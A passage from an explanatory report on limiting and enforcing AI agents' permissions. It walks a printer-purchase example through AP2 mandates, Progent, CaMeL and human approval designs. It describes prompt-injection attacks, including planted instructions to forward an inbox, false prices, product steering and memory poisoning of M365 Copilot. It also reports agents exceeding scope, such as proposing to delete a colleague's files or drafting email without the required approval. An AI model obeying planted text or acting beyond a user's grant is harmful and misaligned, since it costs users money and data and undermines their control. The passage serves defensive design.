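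*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, suggests dealing with careless delegation through *meta-permissions*, which would limit which permissions an agent may give to others. An agent that is good at buying printers but bad at judging whether other agents are trustworthy could keep its permission to buy, but need a third party to approve any transfer of that permission.

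Ibrahim and Li object to relying on tokens alone, because a token's contents stay the same after the server issues it, even if circumstances change. They propose keeping a live record of who has delegated what to whom, with conditions such as "valid only on secure hardware", and checking it at every request. An agent would get access only if both the delegation and the organisation's existing rules allowed it. This seems to suit a company that can keep one record for all its systems. But three unrelated shops are unlikely to share such a record, so a shopping agent probably has to carry its grant.

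### Permissions that depend on the risk

*Intelligent AI Delegation* also argues that permissions should depend on what could go wrong. For routine tasks that are easy to undo, agents would have standing permissions, based on criteria such as a current safety certificate or a good reputation score. For high-stakes tasks, such as in healthcare, an agent would get permission only when it needed it and only until the task ended, sometimes with a person's approval first. An attacker can trick a program with valid credentials into misusing them, which is called the *confused deputy* problem. Granting permissions only when needed is meant to reduce this problem, because an attacker can't exploit a permission that the agent doesn't have yet.

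Tomašev and colleagues count sending an external email as irreversible, but a customer can usually return a printer. So the email to Alice might need a stricter permission than the $300 purchase, even though sending it costs nothing.

Reputation seems like a poor basis for standing permissions. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could earn a good score by accepting only easy tasks. They would cancel an agent's permissions if its score suddenly dropped, but the harm may already be done by then. An agent that has made a thousand good purchases can still be hijacked by a malicious product page on the next one. It would be safer to give standing permissions only where a hijacked agent could do little damage, whatever its record.

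### One printer, $300, two hours

For the printer errand, the user could give the shopping agent a grant at 14:00, and the agent could give its helper a narrower one five minutes later.

| | Shopping agent | Helper agent |
|---|---|---|
| Acts for | The user | The user, through the shopping agent |
| May do | Read product pages and buy one printer at three named shops | Read product pages at the same shops |
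| May spend | At most $300, including delivery and tax | Nothing |
| Valid | 14:00 to 16:00 | 14:05 to 14:35 |
| May pass on | Permission to read product pages | Nothing |

If a malicious product page hijacks the helper, the helper can recommend a bad printer but can't buy one. If the page hijacks the shopping agent, the user could lose up to $300. So it makes sense for the helper to read the unfamiliar pages and for the shopping agent to receive only a short list of models and prices. (The list itself could still carry planted instructions, so it should have a fixed format with little room for free text.)

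The email to Alice needs a separate grant, because the email service isn't one of the three shops. If that service offers only a general permission to send mail, the user can give that permission to an intermediary instead of the agent. Zhou and Zhang describe a design called SUDP, in which the user approves a standardised description of one operation. A custodian holds the credentials and carries out only the operation that matches the description. If the description includes Alice's address and the exact text, the agent can't correct a price afterwards without asking the user again.

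### The same limits as a signed mandate

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) can record most of the limits on the purchase. Google announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* is based on *mandates*, which are signed records of what an agent may buy and pay for. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop, while a Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. If the user won't be at the checkout, they first approve *open* mandates, which contain conditions, and the agent later signs *closed* mandates for one specific order.

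Using the fields in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the user's open mandates would include:

- `checkout.line_items`: a quantity of 1, and the product codes of the acceptable printers
- `payment.amount_range`: US dollars, with a maximum of 30000, because AP2 counts in cents
- `payment.allowed_payees`: the three shops
- `exp`: an expiry time 7,200 seconds after the mandates' creation
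- `cnf`: the agent's public key, so that no other program can use the mandates

The agent drafts these conditions, but a program without AI must show them to the user and get consent, for instance with a fingerprint. After the agent chooses a printer, the shop signs the order and the agent signs closed mandates for that exact order. The company that holds the user's card details checks the payment against the $300 limit before releasing a payment token, and the shop checks the goods against the user's conditions. These checks must also run in code without AI, because AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker.

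This settles two points that the original instruction left open. The $300 limit applies to the final payment, so it covers delivery and tax if the shop charges for them in the same payment. If the shop adds an ink subscription as a separate item, the order fails because the goods have to match the mandate exactly. Splitting the mandates also protects the user's bargaining position. The budget is in the Payment Mandate, so a shop that uses an outside payment processor needn't learn that the user was willing to pay $300.

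AP2 can't easily express "any good printer", because the item condition needs product codes. The helper would have to compare printers first, and the user would then sign for, say, four acceptable models. Leaving out the item condition would be more convenient but would let the agent spend $300 on anything in the shop. The helper would also need a separate read-only token, because AP2 version 0.2 doesn't cover passing a mandate from one agent to another.

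Developers may also read the amounts differently. The documentation defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. If the agent's developer follows the definition and the payment company follows the example, a limit of $300 is written as 30000 and read as $30,000.

A more serious weakness is that a hijacked agent could use the same open mandate at two shops, each of which would see a valid order for one printer under $300. AP2 forbids the agent to do this and suggests that ordinary code should control the agent's signing key. But under AP2, payment companies "may" reject overlapping mandates and are not required to. The user's limit of one printer therefore depends on the agent provider having built that control well, or on a payment company choosing to track how mandates are used. AP2 would be better if it required the payment company to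 accept each one-off mandate only once, since it already treats the agent as a potential attacker.

AP2 also lets the agent provider sign a mandate instead of the user, if it has shown the user the conditions and obtained their consent. This is simpler because the user doesn't need a digital credential. But if the user later denies having agreed to the purchase, the mandate proves only that the provider recorded their consent.

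Under the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which shops and agents can use to arrange an order, AP2 mandates apply only if both the shop and the agent's platform have declared support for them. At other shops, the user may have to fall back on a logged-in browser, preferably with a payment card that has its own low limit.

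## How are an agent's limits written down and enforced while it works?

A valid credential can show that an agent may send email or spend up to $300, but not that the user wants the next email or purchase, because the agent chooses its own route to the goal. Ibrahim and Li describe a coding assistant asked to write tests for a new feature. It decides to open a design document on a shared drive, reads it with another program, and later sends code to a repository. These steps fall under different permission systems, and nobody listed them beforehand.

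Prompt injection can also change the steps an agent takes. Anthropic says every web page, embedded document, advertisement and script that a browser agent loads could carry planted instructions. A hijacked agent still has valid credentials, so some system has to check its actions as they happen.

### How often planted instructions still work

How often prompt injections succeed depends heavily on the model, the kind of attack and how many tries the attacker gets. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts worked. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no model resisted every attack. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several companies, so the weakness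 probably lies in the way models in general follow instructions.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 tries succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says Gray Swan's scenarios come from a recurring public competition and involve irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or making unintended payments. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* notes further improvement in a later Anthropic model.

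A run of 129 scenarios with no successful attacks doesn't rule out a small failure rate. If 1% of such attacks worked, and the scenarios were independent, a tester would still see no successes about a quarter of the time. A 1% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can plant text on thousands of pages.

Recent benchmarks with different attacks also show less reassuring results. In *INFUSE* (2026), a language model judged that 19.6% of attacked runs had gone wrong, while a simpler automatic check found 15.4%. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tests attacks that tamper with the user's own task. Their success rates ranged from 11% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23% against DeepSeek V3.1. *Spotlighting*, a defence that marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, lowered those two rates by only one to three percentage points and didn't help Kimi K2.5 at all.

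One reason for the spread is that models have improved since the older tests were written. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a widely used 2024 benchmark, with one of the benchmark's attacks. GPT-5.6-Luna, a cheap recent model, resisted all 40. A second model then rewrote the attacks so that they stayed on the user's topic, took effect only under some condition, and altered the content of an action instead of adding a new one. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks worked. A model with a perfect score on an old benchmark may therefore still be vulnerable to newer attacks.

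### Choosing a plan that needs less authority

If some attacks will get through, it helps to limit what a hijacked agent can do. Zhou and Zhang sort ways to do this into four families. *Policy specification* turns people's wishes into rules. *Identity and delegation* ties those rules to whoever is acting, for example through tokens and mandates that carry a user's permission. *Action and resource enforcement* checks what the agent tries to do, and *information-flow control* governs what happens to data after the agent reads it.

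The agent's choice of plan comes before any of these. Suppose one shopping agent picks a printer by reading public product pages. Another first searches the user's mailbox for old ink receipts to learn which brand they like. Both buy a decent printer for under $300. The second agent's plan needs the mailbox, so a system that only removes unused permissions would let it keep that access, even though the user's task never required it.

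Zhou and Zhang express this as a condition on plans. Let Π_q(g) be the plans that reach a goal g with at least quality q. Let A(π) be the permissions that a plan π needs, and G the permissions available under the current grant. The agent should look for a plan π in Π_q(g) such that

A(π) ⊆ G

The plan should need no more than the grant, G, allows. If G covers reading product pages, one purchase and one email to Alice, the first agent's plan passes. The second plan fails because G doesn't cover reading the mailbox. When no adequate plan passes, the agent can ask for a wider grant, offer a lesser result or ask the user what they meant.

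If several plans pass the checks, the agent still has to choose between them. One might open sensitive files on the user's own computer, while another sends less sensitive data to an outside company. Neither is better for everyone, so Zhou and Zhang suggest showing the user the trade-off. That seems sensible for a company deciding how its agents should handle customer records, but few people will want to compare plans for a routine task such as buying a printer.

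### Rules from people and rules from the task

Somebody still has to write down what G contains. In AgentSpec, one of the systems in the survey, people write rules that run when a specified event occurs, such as when an agent is about to make a payment. ShieldAgent instead extracts rules from an organisation's policy documents. In both systems, a rule can only use facts the checking program can observe. A rule against buying subscriptions won't stop the printer's ink plan if the shop's order data doesn't mark it as a subscription.

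Nobody can write a separate set of rules for every task, so other systems derive the rules from the task itself. These systems might also derive rules from an attacker's text, so Conseca, another system in the survey, uses only context that somebody has designated as trusted to write its rules.

Even a trusted source shouldn't influence every decision. In Zhou and Zhang's example, the user's grant lets the agent send a report to a partner contact. A trusted directory identifies that contact as Alice, which is evidence for a choice the user has already permitted. An instruction in a document to copy in Bob would require new authority, which the document can't grant. Restricting the form of an answer doesn't solve this. If an agent asks a source whether a draft is approved for release, a bare "yes" carries almost no information but can still lead the agent to send confidential data out of the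 company. The agent has to know whether that source may approve releases.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that derives rules before the agent reads anything from outside. A language model receives the user's request and the list of available tools, then writes down which tools the task needs and with what settings. The model can make mistakes, but no attacker has yet had a chance to influence it. These initial rules alone cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5%, with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, running the agent.

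### Progent checks every tool call

An agent acts on the world by calling tools, and each call has a name and some *arguments*, such as a recipient or an amount. Progent sits between the agent and its tools and compares every call with the current rules. For the printer errand, simplified rules might look like this:

```
allow buy_item   when shop in [A, B, C] and quantity == 1 and total <= 300
allow send_email when to == "alice@example.com"
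```

If a call matches no rule, Progent blocks it and tells the agent why, so the agent can try something else and finish the task. People can also add fixed rules that apply to every task, including ones that forbid certain calls. Ordinary code checks each call against the rules, so even if a planted instruction persuades the agent to try emailing a stranger, the code blocks the email unless a rule allows it.

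Progent's rules can check only the information in a tool call. If `buy_item` takes a product code and no total, Progent can't check the price. The first rule also applies to each call separately, so the agent could buy a printer twice. ToolFence, a related system in the survey, adds running budgets.

Fixed rules would make some legitimate tasks impossible. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. At first, Progent only lets the agent find that email. The agent then finds that the list involves summarising recent messages and posting the summary to the user's account on the messaging service Slack. This requires three more tools, so a language model proposes new rules that include them.

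An attacker would like to propose new rules as well, so Progent compares each proposal with the existing policy. Let calls(P) be the set of tool calls that a policy P allows. A change from P to P′ is a *narrowing* if

calls(P′) ⊆ calls(P)

and an *expansion* otherwise. An SMT solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, works out which it is. Lowering the printer budget to $250 is a narrowing. Lowering the budget and adding a fourth shop is an expansion, because the new policy would allow a purchase that the old one blocked. Progent applies narrowings automatically, but an expansion needs approval. The agent's permissions can therefore only shrink between approvals, a property Shi and colleagues call *monotonic confinement*.

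In the to-do example, one of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. The model that proposes rules may detect the attack. If it doesn't and proposes allowing the email, the solver classifies the change as an expansion, and whoever approves expansions can refuse it.

The full system reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark covering banking, travel, Slack and office work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Rules written by people reduced the ASB attack success rate to zero.

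These impressive results don't test monotonic confinement, because the approver in the main experiments accepted every expansion, to imitate a careless user. The low attack success rates therefore came mostly from the language model writing good rules, including when attackers targeted the updates directly. When Progent rejected every expansion automatically, attacks succeeded slightly less often. With a careful human reviewer, no attacks succeeded.

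*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticised an earlier version of Progent because planted text could lead the updater to loosen the rules, and because the guarantees depend on somebody writing correct policies. The solver answers most of the first objection, though it relies on a person to approve any expansion of the policy. Only 6% of updates in the AgentDojo tests needed approval, but people may not keep reading such requests carefully. The second objection stands, because the solver can check that a new policy is narrower than the old one but not that the old one was right.

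The starting figure of 39.9% is also out of date. With Claude Sonnet 4 running the agent, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent, and 0.5% with it. Progent still helped this more resistant model, but it cut the attack success rate by far fewer percentage points.

### Confining web requests and programs

Progent doesn't cover agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking, as Perplexity's Comet does. A call such as "click at this position" doesn't show whether the button there buys a printer or opens its manual. Zhou and Zhang describe ceLLMate, which intercepts the requests that the browser sends to websites and links actions such as making a purchase to the requests that carry them out. If the user hasn't permitted a purchase, ceLLMate can block the request sent by the "Place order" button, however the agent came to click it.

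This requires somebody to work out which requests make a purchase on each site, and to do so again when the site changes. A system that recognises only the old checkout request might miss the new one. Blocking every unfamiliar request would be safer but would break a lot of ordinary browsing.

Tools need confining too, because a tool is a program and can do more than its name suggests. For example, an agent might call a tool that converts a document to PDF. The call looks harmless and passes Progent's check, but the tool could also read other files and send them to a server. AgentBound restricts the processes that run tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol. A suitable limit would confine the converter to one folder and block internet access, and it would hold even if the tool's author were malicious.

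An agent may have permission to edit a file called "report", but somebody could make that name point to a different file between the permission check and the edit. ZTAC first identifies the file the name refers to, then checks at the moment of use that the agent is reaching the same file.

Confinement covers actions that a check on tool calls misses, but it uses less information about their purpose. A network filter can detect that an email is leaving and perhaps where it is going, but the user's reason for sending it is found only in the task. Zhou and Zhang compare what these systems cover but don't give attack rates or completion rates, so it is harder to judge how often these systems make tasks fail than it is for Progent.

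### CaMeL separates planning from reading

Information-flow control addresses the harm that comes from combining actions an agent may have good reason to take, such as reading private mail and sending messages. CaMeL, a design from 2025, tracks where each piece of data came from and decides where it may go. It uses a *privileged* language model that receives the user's request but none of the outside text, and a *quarantined* model that reads the outside text but can't use any tools.

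The privileged model begins by writing a program for the whole task. For part of the printer errand, the program might be:

```
page  = open_page(chosen_printer)
price = quarantined_model("What does this printer cost?", page)
if price <= 300:
    buy_item(chosen_printer)
    send_email(to=alice, body="Bought a printer for $" + price)
```

A special interpreter then runs the program. If the product page contains an instruction to forward the user's mail, only the quarantined model reads it. The instruction may cause that model to return a wrong price, but the model can't add a line to the program, so the program has no step that forwards the mail. In computer security, this property is called *control-flow integrity*. The page can still affect which of the existing steps run. A false price of $200 would lead the program to make the purchase, and a separate payment cap would be needed to stop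 the order if it really cost $400.

The interpreter also labels the data, recording that `price` came from a shop's page, as it would record that a message from the mailbox was private. Before each tool call, it checks those labels against a policy, which might forbid emailing private data to anyone not entitled to read it. Such policies need exceptions, because otherwise an agent that had read the user's mail could never tell Alice anything about it, but loose exceptions would undo much of the protection. *Declassification* is a permitted release of restricted data, and *endorsement* lets less trusted data influence a protected decision.

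*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that in the original tests, CaMeL stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks while keeping task performance at a comparable level. Later tests confirmed the security result but showed a much larger loss of task performance.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with five models on a version of AgentDojo that splits the work among several agents. Each model faced 949 attacked tasks. CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2% on average, and from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1. All the remaining successful attacks used messages between agents. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn against reading this as general immunity, because stronger attacks that adapt to the model have succeeded elsewhere.

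These tests ran with the data policies switched off, so the results show how well CaMeL protects the program's steps but do not cover its rules about private data.

On 112 professional tasks from the AssetOpsBench benchmark, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The drop will probably keep shrinking as models get better at writing programs. But part of it comes from CaMeL's design, because the privileged model has to plan without seeing what the tools return. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance to get reasonable results. A request like "do what's on the to-do list in this email" is harder still, because the plan depends on text that the privileged model mustn't read. Progent can handle that task if someone approves the extra permissions.

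### How "send this summary to Alice" becomes "may send mail"

A user's limit can be lost between controls even when each control works correctly. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who permits an agent to send one summary, S, to Alice. The system records the content and recipient correctly in its policy, then requests a credential from the mail service, which offers only a general permission to send mail. When the agent tries to send S to Bob, the mail service checks the credential, finds it genuine and delivers the message. The service never received the user's restriction, so it couldn't enforce it.

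Their second condition describes what went wrong:

α(𝓔(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the policy the user approved, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects it permits. M(P) is the machinery that implements the policy, made up of credentials and enforcement rules, and 𝓔(M(P)) is the set of all effects this machinery would allow. The function α translates those technical effects into the policy's terms, for instance by identifying an address as Alice's. The condition requires every effect the machinery allows to stay within the approved policy.

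In the email example, ⟦P⟧ has one member:

- send S to Alice

With the general credential, the effects on the left-hand side include:

- send S to Alice
- send S to Bob
- send the user's tax return to Bob

The last two aren't in ⟦P⟧, so the condition fails as soon as the system issues the credential, even if the agent never writes to Bob. An intermediary such as SUDP's custodian, which sends only the approved text to the approved recipient, fixes this by reducing the left-hand side to the one permitted email. A Progent rule that allows only that text and that recipient would have the same effect, as long as the agent has no other way to reach the mail service.

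The controls may also be stricter than the policy. If the intermediary rejects Alice's message because of a stray space, the condition still holds, but the user's task fails.

Enforcing a policy depends heavily on correctly identifying what each tool call will do. If Alice's address is a mailing list, a system that treats it as one person will approve a message that reaches a whole department. Tools also have effects that can't be inferred from their names, and these can change. If a translation tool starts sending text to an outside company, it discloses that text even though the agent calls the tool exactly as before. Zhou and Zhang propose *effect contracts*, which would list what each tool may read, send and change, so that a checker could compare the list with the policy before allowing a call. An incomplete contract would give false assurance, and someone would have to recheck the contract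 whenever the tool changed. Even so, using contracts would be better than granting permissions according to a tool's name.

Ordinary attack tests can easily miss this kind of failure. They usually record what the agent did, but the condition also covers what it could have done. An agent with a credential that lets it email anyone might pass a thousand tests because none of the attacks included an instruction to do so. Zhou and Zhang therefore want benchmarks to check for unused permissions too.

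### Which attacks the design rules out

A limit prevents an attack by design when the attack fails even though the model has been completely fooled. Training and filters can't promise that, because they depend on the model or the filter recognising the attack. The difference showed when Chang and colleagues tried several defences against their 40 rewritten attacks:

| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
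|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Plans before reading outside text | 1 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| PromptArmor | A language model removes suspected instructions | 3 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| DeBERTa detector | A small model flags suspected instructions | 3 of 40 | 16 of 40 |

A fourth defence, MELON, let through eight attacks, one more than succeeded with no defence. MELON compares how the agent behaves when it can see the user's task with how it behaves when the task is masked. An attack that waits for a particular condition can stay inactive during this test. One extra attack is too small a difference to show that MELON made things worse, but it clearly didn't help.

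CaMeL let through the fewest attacks, but this may be partly because it completed only 11 of 40 tasks, which gave attackers fewer chances to corrupt a result. PromptArmor seems the better choice for a low-stakes agent, such as one that compares printers. Relying on a filter like PromptArmor alone would be hard to justify for an agent with access to a company's payroll, because an attacker can keep rewording a malicious instruction until the filter misses it.

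What the outside limits can rule out depends on what the attacker wants:

| Attacker's aim | Progent's rules | Confinement | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a step the task doesn't need, such as forwarding the inbox | Prevented if no rule allows it and nobody approves one | Prevented if the request or program has no permitted route | Prevented, because outside text can't add steps |
| Change the recipient or amount of an expected step | Prevented if a rule fixes that value | Prevented only if the value is visible at that level | Prevented if the user's request or a data policy fixes it |
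| Promote a worse printer among permitted ones | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |
| Put a false price in the summary | Not prevented | Not prevented | Not prevented |

Shi and colleagues put the third kind of attack outside Progent's scope and left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel. They argue that anyone who controls the information can mislead a human in the same way. That is a fair reason to exclude such attacks from a test of permissions, but they can still leave a user with the wrong hotel.

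Attacks on an agent's memory can get around limits that work well within a single task. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on Microsoft's M365 Copilot in which text planted in an ordinary document caused the assistant to store a malicious instruction once the user answered a harmless question. The instruction then affected later conversations. A system that tracks untrusted data may lose track of the instruction once it is stored, because the agent later reads it from its own memory, which it treats as trusted. Saving to memory therefore needs the same checks as sending an email, and the stored text has to keep the label of the document it came from.

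A false price in the summary is harder to deal with, because the user authorised a summary and the agent sent one to Alice. A more resistant model makes this kind of attack rarer. For facts in a reliable record, a simpler remedy is to have ordinary code copy them. Here, the code can copy the price from the payment receipt, so the agent never has to take it from the seller's page.

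## When should an agent have to stop and ask a person?

Rules can settle only the cases somebody foresaw. In other cases an agent can stop and ask for *approval*, which Zhou and Zhang define as a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive operation or of a wider grant. People read requests less carefully when they get a lot of them, so asking about everything may not be the safest approach.

Suppose the shopping agent opens 30 web pages, orders a printer and emails Alice. If it has to ask about every action, the user gets 32 requests. If it has to ask only about risky actions, the user gets two, for the order and the email. If it has to ask only when it needs a wider grant, the user gets one, for the email. The agent's grant already lets it buy any printer under $300, but the user kept the decision about the email.

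The first design relies on the user's attention, and the second relies on someone sorting actions correctly by risk. The third, which Progent uses for changes to its rules, relies on the grant being narrow enough.

### What it costs to ask

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared three designs in a study of 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. Each person supervised the same simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

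| Design | Requests per person | Seconds spent | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 18.0 | 142 | 59.6% |
| A model passes doubtful actions to the user | 10.0 | 120 | 53.9% |
| The user writes rules beforehand | 10.9 | 129, including writing the rules | 39.6% |

Approving everything took about eight seconds per request. Whether that is worth it depends on the chance that an action is unwanted (p), the chance that the user notices (d), the harm the action would do (H) and the cost of the interruption (c). A request is worth making if

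p × d × H > c

Suppose 1% of orders are wrong and each wrong order costs $60. If users catch 60% of the wrong orders when asked to approve them, each request saves 36 cents on average. If they catch only 5%, it saves 3 cents, which is less than the value of eight seconds of their time at $20 an hour. The share they catch also falls as requests increase, because each request makes users a little less likely to read the next one.

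Timing matters too, because an early mistake can ruin every later step. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model that places checks where they should minimise the total time for a task, including the time to find and redo mistakes. In a test with 48 people, these intermediate checks cut the time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. For the printer purchase, the obvious time to check is after the agent has chosen one but before it pays.

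### What people do with the requests

The largest body of data comes from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. The figure had risen to 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove that users are careless, since most commands are safe and should be approved.

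In a controlled experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline in attention is known as *approval fatigue*.

Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing manual approval with its own automatic system, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own code. The decline is harder to dismiss, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may simply have been those who clicked fastest.

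Independent research relies more on what people say they do. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to describe their own behaviour favourably in surveys, so they are probably less careful in practice than these figures suggest.

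Experienced users also change how they supervise. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, the use of automatic approval rose from 20% among new users to over 40% among the most experienced, while the rate of interruptions rose from 5% to about 9%. Watching and stepping in works well for code that the user can restore, but badly for an email that has already been sent by the time the user objects.

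Some people give up on approval altogether. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for instance, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code that file contains to run.

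### Rules that the user writes beforehand

If a user writes a rule once, the agent shouldn't need to ask the same question again. Yan's participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions.

When those decisions came back as requests, the participants approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who had to approve everything. For a $25 airport lounge pass, the figures were 61% and 32%. Yan can't say why, and the money wasn't real. Some participants may also have wanted a lounge pass, which would make approving it reasonable. But in 24 of the 56 cases where a participant had said before the simulation that the assistant should never take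 a particular action, they approved it anyway.

The categories were also too broad. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the airport ride the user had requested, and an "allow" rule would have let the agent buy the lounge pass. A rule such as "Allow one printer from these three shops, up to $300" specifies much more clearly what the agent may buy. Yan suggests that software could detect repeated approvals, such as for messages to the same person, and propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm. For actions that are easy to undo, it could show a short countdown in which the user can cancel.

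Without such help, people may write rules that are far too loose. Nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version have written a rule that lets it run shell commands, and Anthropic says many of these rules allow practically anything.

### Permissions predicted from past choices

Software can also try to predict how the user would answer. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an assistant should share in various situations. Their system combined each person's earlier answers with those of similar people. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, and 94.4% of those for which its confidence was high. Accuracy fell to 66.9% for people with no earlier answers, but a handful of answers improved it considerably.

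An 85% success rate means about one wrong decision in seven. That may be tolerable when an agent shares a preferred airline, but not when it shares a medical record. Predictions also reproduce bad habits. If someone approves 97% of requests without reading them, a program that approves every request will predict that person's choices with 97% accuracy. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences.

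### A second model that screens actions

In Anthropic's auto mode, a second AI model approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Reading files and editing them within the project need no check, but most other actions do. The second model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to make a bad decision. If the second model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the user.

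In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In an earlier test, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. It usually detected the danger in the cases it missed, but was wrong about whether the user had consented. Anthropic says auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes work.

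According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode became the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, and later versions start in auto mode on every plan. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found much higher error rates when they independently tested the automatic approvers in three products (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*). Claude Code's approver approved 54% of the actions outside the permitted scope, compared with 80% for Qwen Code's and 93% for Codex's. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the approver allowed it.

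These actions were harder to judge than Anthropic's plainly dangerous commands, because 132 of the 143 broke an unstated rule. When Yang and colleagues added one sentence stating the permitted scope, the approvers missed only 8% to 26% of those 132 actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. Switching to a stronger model brought no consistent improvement. With the extra sentence, the agents also completed 384 runs without proposing any out-of-scope actions, so clearer instructions may help more than a better approver.

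The approver may also lack information about what a command will do. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Caper, which first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace. A second model then decides, based on which files changed, whether to keep the result. In tests where tools secretly damaged files, harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% under six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1% of the matching harmless commands. But it can't test an email or a payment this way, because it can't undo either one.

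People may not know that a model is deciding for them. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer they could barely control. In one test, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though the user had set that permission to "Needs approval".

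### A request to spend more than $300

Suppose the agent finds a good printer for $289, but delivery and tax bring the total to $318. A poor request would ask "Allow the agent to use the payment tool?" and offer "Yes" and "Always". A useful one would contain the following:

| Part of the request | What the user reads |
|---|---|
| Action | Buy one printer for $318: $289 for the printer, $12 for delivery and $17 in tax. Your limit is $300. |
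| Recipient | Shop B gets the money, your name and your delivery address. |
| Added access | $18 more than you allowed, for this order only. The permission ends in 15 minutes. |
| Can you undo it? | You can return the printer within 30 days, but you won't get the $12 for delivery back. |
| Less intrusive option | Shop A has a slower printer for $279 in total, which is within your limit. |

The agent should let the user choose the $318 printer, the $279 one, or neither. If the user doesn't answer, the agent shouldn't buy anything. Salerno and colleagues also recommend distinguishing between refusing one action and refusing the whole approach. Here, the user could reject the $318 printer or tell the agent to stop suggesting anything over $300.

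As with the summary to Alice, ordinary code should fill in the price and the recipient, here from the shop's order. The approval should cover only that exact order, so the agent needs to make a new request if the price rises to $325. The approval shouldn't cover the email to Alice, because the user still has to read that text and can't do so properly until the agent knows what it bought.

### Does approval protect users or blame them?

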